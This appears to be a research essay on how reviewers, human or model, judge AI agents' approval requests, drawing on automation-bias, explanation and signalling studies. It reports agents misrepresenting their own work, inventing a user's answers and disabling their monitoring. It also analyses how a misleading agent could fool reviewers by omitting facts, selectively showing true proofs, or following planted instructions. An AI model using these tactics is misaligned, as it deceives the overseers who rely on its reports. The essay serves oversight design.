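Models can defer to a checker just as people can, so having a model review actions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their coding agents, may not avoid automation bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code, with notes from a code-analysis program, some of which were false. A false assurance said that the code contained a safety check when it didn't, and a false alarm said that an existing check was missing. The model could disprove either kind by reading the code.

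False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat detected 64% of flawed code when given false assurances, down from 75% when given true notes about the same operations. In a later replication, two of the seven models lost 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on sound code from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

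Models are more likely to check a verdict that reports an error than one that reports none. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could spot most false assurances, but in an ordinary audit it usually didn't check them. The medical students, by contrast, followed false alerts about as readily as they trusted the checker when it raised no alert.

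Better instructions did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% in a second set, a change that could have been chance. A separate model call worked better. It compared each note with the code and passed any contradictions to the reviewing model. On 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. An automated reviewer of agent actions could use the same approach, with one call to check each "holds" verdict against the recorded action and another to decide whether to approve the action.

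Models may defer more to prose than to a tool's output. In a small pilot, Roy and colleagues had four Claude models answer yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The strongest model abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases with the tool and in 10 of 13 with the sentence. The weakest model usually abandoned its correct answer with either one.

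Roy and colleagues caution that the two versions differed in more than their source. For instance, the model always saw the sentence but saw the tool's result only if it called the tool. With 20 questions, the exact rates mean little, but the result fits Anthropic's decision to remove an agent's prose before its automated reviewer sees an action. The models' revised answers almost never mentioned the earlier disagreement with the finding, so a person reading them later would usually not have known that the answer had changed.

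### What European law expects of overseers

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, by name. Article 14 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. An agent that rejects job applications could count as high-risk, but one that emails invoices to an auditor probably would not.

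These requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment in 2026 postponed them. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Providers also have little official guidance on how to comply. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

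Being aware of automation bias is probably the least effective of these protections. Lyell and colleagues warned their students, but most still relied on a faulty checker. The power to override a system helps only if something on the screen gives the overseer a reason to override it.

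## How explanations change what people accept

A model's explanation might give a reviewer a reason to refuse an action, because the reviewer can notice when the argument for it is weak. But most explanations argue for the action they accompany, so they can just as easily give the reviewer a reason to approve. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati) asks how far explanations explain a decision and how far they merely advocate for it. The two approval rates can help answer this, because an explanation that informs would raise the reviewer's ability to tell good actions from bad ones (d′), while pure advocacy would only shift the reviewer's leaning (c).

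### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

Many studies have found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all of the studies they reviewed, the AI would have done better on its own. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%, as would anyone who always agreed with it. The improvement therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people judge the AI's advice, because they may just have agreed with it more often.

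Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a written argument for a logic answer. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

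In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations saved time, but they did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it.

### Hard science problems and five kinds of answer

Language models can write explanations that are much more persuasive than a few highlighted words. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds on people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. The participants had finished high school, and each received eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every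 correct judgement.

Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation, written by a second model that was told to argue that the answer was correct. A third group saw the full reasoning trace, the long working text that R1 produces before it answers, and a fourth saw a short summary of that trace. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right or wrong.

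If accepting an answer counts as approving it, the results convert to d′ and c as follows.

| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
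| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Another table in the paper implies slightly different percentages, such as 55% of wrong answers accepted with the full trace, but the ranking by d′ stays the same.

Even the best groups judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and had a d′ below 0.6.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. The figures support "persuasive" better than "not informative". Both kinds of text made people more inclined to accept answers, as the more negative values of c show. But the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance by about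 14 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones. If these texts had carried no information, d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, would have stayed at 0.16, but it rose in every group that saw an explanation.

With so few people, however, these increases could be due to chance. Each d′ comes from about 200 judgements, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of roughly 0.5, and the largest difference in the table is 0.41. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the explanations were informative.

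Palod and colleagues state in their introduction that the trace and the one-sided explanation both "significantly increased false trust" relative to the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their results, it was highest for people who saw only the answer (47.3%) and lower in all four groups with explanations (40.9% to 43.9%). Their significance tests don't settle whether the trace or the one-sided explanation changed false trust relative to the answer alone, because they compare each group only with the one that saw reasons for and against.

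Two of the 12 tests on participants' judgements were statistically significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one, and people who saw only the answer were less accurate than people who saw both sides. Both results are fragile. When Palod and colleagues compared the same percentages using a simpler method, the margin of error for each difference included zero.

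The results on what people find helpful are clearer. Participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the two-sided explanation and 57% for the full trace. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards, while the trace was R1's own working text. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Wrong answers may have come with more confusing traces, which would give people a fair reason to doubt them. Still, a company that chose an explanation style from users' ratings would have picked the one-sided explanation, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

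Explanations also seemed to help less when people knew the subject. Participants who said they knew a problem's answer immediately judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly without any explanation, but only 62% when shown reasons for and against. Those who thought they could solve the problem given time did better with both sides, judging 64% correctly compared with 47% without an explanation. Some of these subgroups are tiny, so the exact figures mean little. But a list of possible objections may plausibly distract someone who can already see whether an action is right.

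### Giving both sides

Two-sided explanations were the most promising format in that experiment because only they raised d′ substantially without making people noticeably more inclined to say yes. Compared with one-sided explanations, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6.

How well this works depends on the quality of the objections. In one problem, the AI correctly calculated an integral, and the case against its answer was that the answer would be different if an intermediate step had come out as −1 instead of 1. That is true of almost any calculation and is no reason to think this one was wrong. A model can always find something to say against an action, so objections help a reviewer only if they are stronger for bad actions than for good ones.

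For the supplier invoices, a two-sided screen might look like this:

> For: The auditor is on your approved list and expects the results.
> Against: You asked for "summary totals only", and report.csv contains 214 rows copied from individual invoices.

The second line would stop almost any reviewer. But a model that hadn't opened the file might write "The attachment could contain information you did not mean to share", which is true of any email with an attachment. Reviewers would soon learn to skip that warning, just as they would skip a property that holds for every action. Whoever writes the case against sending the email therefore needs access to the file and the user's instruction, and preferably shouldn't be the agent that proposed sending it, since a planted note may have misled that agent.

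Bansal and colleagues tried a simpler form of the idea in a pilot with 150 people. For one group, they highlighted only the words in a beer review that supported the AI's answer. For another, they also highlighted words that pointed the other way, so that readers would notice a negative ending after a cheerful opening. People who saw both relied less on wrong answers but were slightly less accurate overall than people who saw one side. In the main experiment, showing both sides only when the AI was unsure didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

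### Sources and contradictions

An explanation can also show a reviewer where to look for evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links to sources affect people differently from explanations. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's responses came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

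| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative d′ values in the first two rows mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the right answer tended to sound less plausible than the wrong one. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

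Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and this difference was statistically significant. When Theta gave both, people agreed with wrong answers more often than when it gave sources alone, so adding an explanation removed much of the protection that sources provided.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may exist because careful people were more likely to do so. Theta's links were also better than many that real systems provide, since all were genuine and relevant and most contained accurate information.

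On an approval screen, the equivalent of a source is the evidence itself, such as a link that opens report.csv or shows the user's original instruction beside the action. The program that displays the exact call could supply these links without relying on the agent's explanation.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, a visible contradiction seems to help some readers reject a wrong answer, though most participants agreed anyway.

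### Explanations that save time

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to approval than trivia is. An AI had extracted details from three articles about endangered animals, such as a study's location and main finding. Participants judged whether each of 15 details was correct, and about 30% were wrong. One group of 54 people could consult the full article. A second group of the same size saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant. A third saw a language model's explanation, described to them as another AI's check of the answer.

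Irons and colleagues report overall acceptance and accuracy. If exactly 30% of the details were wrong, these figures imply the following rates.

| Material | Correct details accepted | Wrong details accepted | d′ | c | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.35 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.07 | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.16 | 25 |

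People with the explanation accepted more than twice as many errors as people with the full article. They also accepted nearly every correct detail, so their overall accuracy (81%) wasn't significantly lower than that of the article group (86%), and d′ is almost the same in all three rows. The d′ value of 1.8 is especially rough, because at an acceptance rate of 98%, one percentage point changes d′ by about 0.2. But the change in c is too large to be explained by this imprecision, so the explanation mostly made people more willing to accept details, whether or not they were correct.

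Suppose reviewers behaved like this with the 1,000 requests from the earlier example, 10 of them bad. With the full evidence, they would wrongly refuse about 91 good actions and approve 2.6 bad ones. With an explanation, they would wrongly refuse 19, approve 6 bad ones, and save more than five hours of reading. Whether the saved time and fewer wrong refusals are worth 3.4 more bad approvals depends on the stakes.

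The three paragraphs had the opposite effect, probably because people rejected a detail when they couldn't find confirmation of it there. People shown the paragraphs accepted the fewest errors and still took 13 seconds less per judgement. Irons and colleagues suggest that the results differed because retrieved passages help people find information but leave the judgement to them, whereas the explanation also recommended an answer.

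The explanation did the most harm when answers summarised or listed several things, and little when they were short facts such as a location. An approval request such as "send the reconciled results" is closer to a summary, because the reviewer must put together several facts to judge it. Participants who saw the explanation also trusted the AI that had extracted the details more than the other groups did, although they didn't trust the explanation itself more than the other groups trusted the article or paragraphs. On an approval screen, a fluent explanation might likewise increase a reviewer's trust in the agent, even if the reviewer doesn't find the explanation especially good.

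The participants had no stake in the data beyond taking part, and the researchers acknowledge that professional curators might be more careful. The prompt also told the model to justify each answer, but the model sometimes refused and explained why a wrong answer was wrong. People therefore accepted about 60% of the errors even though some of the explanations gave reasons to reject them.

### When the explanation defends a falsehood

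In the experiments so far, some explanations supported wrong answers because the AI had made a mistake or the researchers wanted a mix of right and wrong answers. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations meant to mislead. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could change their answer. In half the design the AI gave only the label, and in the other half it added a reason beginning "This is true because" or "This is false because". Some labels were honest and others were deliberately wrong.

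A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the harm therefore came from the label, and the explanation increased it by a little under half. An agent that asks for approval has in effect already labeled its action as fine.

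Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they hadn't planned this comparison. They suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many people were leaning towards the truth to begin with. Someone who first rates a false headline 2 can move down by only one point after an honest explanation but up by three after a deceptive one.

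Some deceptive explanations were less convincing when their logic was bad. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's true-or-false label is right. When the AI defended a false headline with an invalid argument, people believed the headline 0.35 points less than when the argument was valid. For true headlines that the AI called false, the difference was similar in size (0.31) but not statistically significant. Readers therefore do notice some flaws in reasoning, which partly contradicts a 1978 study by Langer and others that Danry and colleagues cite. That study found that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a reason, even a meaningless one.

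Checking the logic would not have helped much with report.csv. The argument "The file contains the results you asked me to send, so I should send it" is valid, but its premise is false, and a reviewer can discover that only by looking at the file.

People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were no better than others at resisting deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated what they knew.

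The explanations came from GPT-3, which is several generations old, and the researchers selected the best from several attempts. Danry and colleagues expect newer models to be able to deceive people far more persuasively. The 2026 experiments with newer models don't measure that directly, because the researchers didn't try to make the explanations as persuasive as possible in either one. They do show that ordinary explanations can be persuasive enough to cause trouble. For example, Irons and colleagues used only a one-paragraph prompt and GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download.

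### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations can also reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept an AI's answer without checking it are often making a choice rather than showing an unavoidable bias. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or just accept it. People tend to pick the option whose benefits, such as the reward for being right, seem most worth the time and mental effort it takes.

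Vasconcelos and colleagues state this account in words. A simplified version for approvals is that checking an action is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the action is bad, q is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss from approving a bad action and C is the cost of checking. Suppose 1% of actions are bad, a check catches 80% of them, and a bad payment would lose €500. The left side is 0.01 × 0.8 × €500 = €4. For someone whose time costs €40 an hour, that justifies six minutes of checking. If the loss is only €20, the same sum justifies 14 seconds, less time than participants took per judgement even in the fastest group of the experiment on extracted details. A reviewer who approves such requests without reading them may be behaving sensibly. An employee who doesn't bear the loss has even less reason to check.

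An explanation can make a reviewer more likely to check an action by showing what to check, so that checking takes less effort. It can also make the action seem safer, which makes the reviewer less likely to check. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. To judge an explanation of a reading comprehension answer, for example, people still had to read the passage.

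They tested their account in five experiments with a total of 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. Mazes suit this test because checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is much faster than finding a route. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard, but made no difference when it was easy. Overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers earned a larger payment. In the final experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was simpler. By contrast, a bonus had no meaningful effect in the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, but only the most accurate 10% of participants could win it.

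*AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that explanations reduce overreliance when they are simpler than the task itself. A difficult task is not enough. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, found that explanations based on the features behind a prediction reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This looks like the opposite of the maze result, but the two findings are compatible if the hard decisions were also hard to check. Someone lost in a maze can still see a wall, but someone who can't solve a difficult integral usually can't spot the wrong step in a solution. This may also be why explanations helped so little with the exam problems.

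Forcing people to think is another way to reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did this by, for instance, making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### Which approval requests meet the condition

A sentence in an agent's explanation helps a reviewer check an action if confirming the sentence takes much less work than judging the action from scratch.

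| What the agent writes | How the reviewer can check it | Is checking cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| "report.csv has 12 rows, one total for each supplier" | Open the file and look | Yes, since redoing the totals could take hours |
| "I took 'old branches' to include the shared ones" | Remember what they meant | Yes, if the reviewer gave the instruction |
| "The auditor needs this file to finish the review" | Ask the auditor | No |
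| "setup.py only installs the packages you need" | Read the script | No, since they would have to read it anyway |

The first sentence is useful even if it is false, because a reviewer who opens the file will see the invoice rows at once. But participants in Kim and colleagues' study mostly ignored links one click away, so showing the first few rows of the file beside the claim would probably work better than a link.

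Checking every sentence of an explanation doesn't reveal what it leaves out. For example, it could be true that the auditor is on the approved list and needs the results, but the file could still contain the forbidden rows. A program can list the fields that no rule mentions, but it can't list everything relevant that a prose explanation omits.

The second sentence in the table could reveal a specification mismatch, which a formal guarantee can't do. The user can quickly check for a mismatch, but an employee approving actions under someone else's instructions may not know what "old branches" meant.

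Explanations can also mention facts that nobody thought to write a rule about. Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier €800. The amount is under the limit and the supplier is on the approved list, so every checked property holds. If the agent adds that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday after an email from an unfamiliar address, most people would stop and phone the supplier. The experiments on explanations did not measure this benefit. Their questions had right answers that didn't depend on what the participant wanted, and the most a model's text could do was help people find them. An experiment on approvals would need some cases where the decisive fact appears only in the explanation and others where the explanation omits it.

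The reviewer must also be able to rely on the agent to report such facts. If the email about the new bank details contained planted instructions and the agent is following them, it will probably not mention the change, and its request will look like a routine payment to a regular supplier.

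## What a misleading model can say in each format

In its explanation, an agent could leave out the change to the supplier's bank details, or falsely write that it phoned the supplier and confirmed the new account. A checker limits the agent more, because the agent can't get a result of "holds" for a false property if the checker's assumptions are true.

Economists have studied this difference since the early 1980s, using models in which a better-informed sender tries to influence someone else's decision. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into models of cheap talk, where the sender can lie without a direct penalty, and models of verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but can't lie. An agent's explanation is close to cheap talk, and a set of checked properties is close to verifiable disclosure.

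### When any message is free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something relevant and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose an agent knows what a task will cost, and every amount from €0 to €1,000 is equally likely. The user wants to grant exactly that amount, but the agent wants €100 more. If the user believed exact figures, the agent would add €100 to each one, so the user would stop believing them. The agent can still credibly say "small" or "large" if the dividing line is €300. The user then grants the average cost in each range, which is €150 for "small" and €650 for "large". An agent whose task costs exactly €300 wants €400, which is midway between the two grants.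 If the task costs less than €300, the agent prefers €150, and if it costs more, the agent prefers €650, so it has no reason to misreport the range.

If the agent wanted only €20 extra, the messages could distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted €250 extra or more, the messages could give the user no information. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

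An approval request leaves less room for compromise, because the reviewer can only say yes or no and a misleading agent wants a yes for every action. If some wording made approval more likely, the agent would use it every time, and the wording would stop carrying information. Economists call such messages "babbling". *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, shows that a sender can reveal everything in equilibrium if its interests are identical to the receiver's, but that neither side gains anything over babbling if their interests are directly opposed. The value of an explanation therefore depends on whether the agent wants what the reviewer wants, which the reviewer usually can't observe.

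### When only true claims are possible

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can report or conceal each fact but can't misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can watch a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

Only some claims are easy to verify. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can easily check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is hard to verify because "best" has no precise meaning. Similarly, "Total at most €2,000" is easy to check, but "This hotel will suit your family" is not, because "suit" is vague.

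Grossman also considers quality that is too costly to verify. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which anyone can observe. An agent's provider could likewise promise to refund any payment that reaches the wrong account. The agent's explanations would still be unverified, but false ones would cost the provider money, giving it a reason to make them rarer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the ends of a continuum, and a refund promise belongs somewhere between them.

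### How much a message must prove

An invented example shows how the two formats affect a decision. Suppose 90% of proposed actions are safe. Approving a safe action gains 1, approving an unsafe one loses 20, and refusing has no effect either way. If p is the chance that an action is safe, approving it is worthwhile when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 20 ≥ 0

This simplifies to 21p ≥ 20, so p must be at least 20/21, or about 95.2%. Without further information, p is 90%, and approving would lose 1.1 on average.

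If a model's explanation is always "safe", the reviewer gets the same message for all 1,000 actions, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. The chance that an action is safe is therefore still 900/1,000, or 90%, after the reviewer reads the explanation. The reviewer should refuse every action, including the 900 safe ones. An honest agent's safe actions would be refused too if the reviewer couldn't distinguish that agent from a misleading one.

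Suppose instead that a checker tests a property that 95% of safe actions satisfy, along with a share g of unsafe ones. Of the 1,000 actions, 855 safe ones and 100 × g unsafe ones pass. The chance that a passing action is safe is

P(safe | holds) = (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × g) = 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.1g)

The proof justifies approval only if this is at least 20/21. That requires 21 × 0.855 ≥ 20 × 0.855 + 2g, or 0.855 ≥ 2g, so g must be below about 43%.

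| Share of unsafe actions that pass (g) | Chance that a passing action is safe | Net gain from approving all that pass, per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +855 |
| 10% | 98.8% | +655 |
| 42.75% | 95.2% | 0 |
| 60% | 93.4% | −345 |
| 100% | 89.5% | −1,145 |

The same arithmetic applies to explanations. A model that said "safe" about 95% of safe actions and 10% of unsafe ones would be as useful to the reviewer as the proof in the second row. But a misleading model can raise that 10% to 100% just by calling every unsafe action safe. To raise g, it has to find unsafe actions that actually satisfy the property, which is easier when the specification is too loose.

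An agent that looks for such gaps can make g much higher than a test on ordinary mistakes suggests. With the earlier rule that covers only attachments, the checker will often catch an agent that leaks invoice rows by accident, because the rows will often be in an attachment, but an agent trying to leak them can put them in the body of the email every time.

The share of unsafe actions also matters. If it is only 1%, as assumed earlier, the chance of safety is 99% before the reviewer sees any message. That is already above the 95.2% threshold, so a result of "holds" can't change the decision, and the check helps only by giving the reviewer a reason to refuse. In every 1,000 actions, refusing those that fail the check would block about 50 safe ones and prevent a loss of 200 × (1 − g), which is worthwhile if g is below about 75%.

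### How faithful real explanations are

A model that always says "safe" is the worst case. Real models often give honest accounts, but even a model with no motive to mislead can give a wrong explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a reasoning trace can consist of logically correct steps that played no part in producing the model's conclusion.

Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model changes its answer because of the hint, a faithful trace should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hidden cues swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

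Those models are now old, and Young's own tests found higher rates of acknowledging hints in most of a newer group. He gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. When the hint was that the user favoured an answer, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time overall.

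Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. This gap matters for approvals because a reviewer usually reads a short finished message, which is closer to a final answer than to a trace. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it in their answers. The omission could also be innocent, since a short answer leaves out most of what is in a long trace, but either way the reviewer doesn't learn what influenced the model.

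These percentages depend on how researchers count. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research suggesting that a trace may omit an influential hint because the model had a limited computation budget, so the trace may be incomplete without being unfaithful. This distinction matters less to a reviewer, because an incomplete account can also mislead them.

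Traces seem more reliable when the model needs them to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that support this, and another that found "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly links a trace's effect on the answer to the difficulty of the task. Deciding to send an email is easy for a current model, so its stated reasons for sending one may be among the less reliable.

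Developers can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts behind it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a test that alters the factor given as decisive in a model's reasoning trace and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. If an agent says it is sending report.csv because the auditor is on the approved list, developers could take the auditor off the list in a simulation and run the agent again. If it still asks to send the file, that reason wasn't decisive. Developers can also use such tests to train models to produce faithful traces, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another.

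An unfaithful trace can still be useful to a monitor. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can reveal a lot about misbehaviour without exactly mirroring the model's computation. If an agent writes "the note tells me to include the raw rows" in its trace, that is a good reason to stop it, even if the rest of the trace is inaccurate. But a trace that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence that the action is safe.

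Agents in real use have also misreported their own work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling, in which the agent seriously misrepresents the state of its work, in 1.8% of them. In one session, a broken tool returned 16 empty replies to questions the agent had put to the user. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions. OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had given a user a false account of its own action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

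A rate of 1.8% is far below that of a model that always misleads, but a reviewer can't use it to decide how far to trust an explanation, because the threshold in the worked example depends on how often the model calls unsafe actions safe. When unsafe actions are rare, a model can misdescribe every one of them and still be accurate overall. The rate also covers only severe overselling, not milder cases, and Transluce's researchers found lies by omission harder to detect because they had to check the whole transcript.

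### Misleading with true guarantees

Omission is also how an agent can mislead with formal guarantees. If the agent chooses which properties to prove, it might put these on the screen beside report.csv:

> Recipient is on the approved list: holds.
> Attachment is smaller than 10 MB: holds.
> Attachment comes from the project folder: holds.

Every line is true and the checker worked correctly, but the file contains the forbidden rows. People already tend to read a short assurance as covering more than it does, so three such assurances may look like a thorough review.

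The effect can be large even when each property is informative. Suppose ten properties are relevant and the screen has room for three. An unsafe action has a 60% chance of satisfying each property, and a safe one has a 98.3% chance, independently of the others. If someone fixes the three properties in advance, an unsafe action has a 21.6% chance (0.6³) of satisfying all three, and a safe one has a 95% chance. If the agent picks the three after seeing which ones hold, an unsafe action needs to satisfy only three of the ten, which happens 98.8% of the time. With the same stakes as before, and 90% of actions again safe, the results are as follows.

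| What the screen shows | Safe actions that pass | Unsafe actions that pass | Chance that a passing action is safe | Net gain from approving all that pass, per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three properties the agent chose | Nearly 100% | 98.8% | 90.1% | −1,075 |
| Three properties fixed in advance | 95.0% | 21.6% | 97.5% | +423 |
| All ten properties | 84.2% | 0.6% | 99.9% | +746 |

When the agent chooses which properties to show, the probability that the action is safe stays close to the reviewer's initial 90%. Three valid proofs are then almost as uninformative as the word "safe" from a model that always outputs it. Real properties aren't independent, so the numbers would differ in practice, but an agent with more properties to choose from will always find it easier to fill the screen with valid proofs.

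### What a reviewer should infer from silence

In theory, a sceptical reviewer can defeat this tactic. Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box without a label is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number.

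Milgrom similarly proves that his salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the buyer's decision. A reviewer who reasoned this way would notice that no line about report.csv rules out invoice rows and conclude that the file contains some.

This works only if the reviewer knows what the agent could have proved. Milgrom acknowledges that in his model the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reviewer who has never thought of invoice rows won't notice that a line about them is missing.

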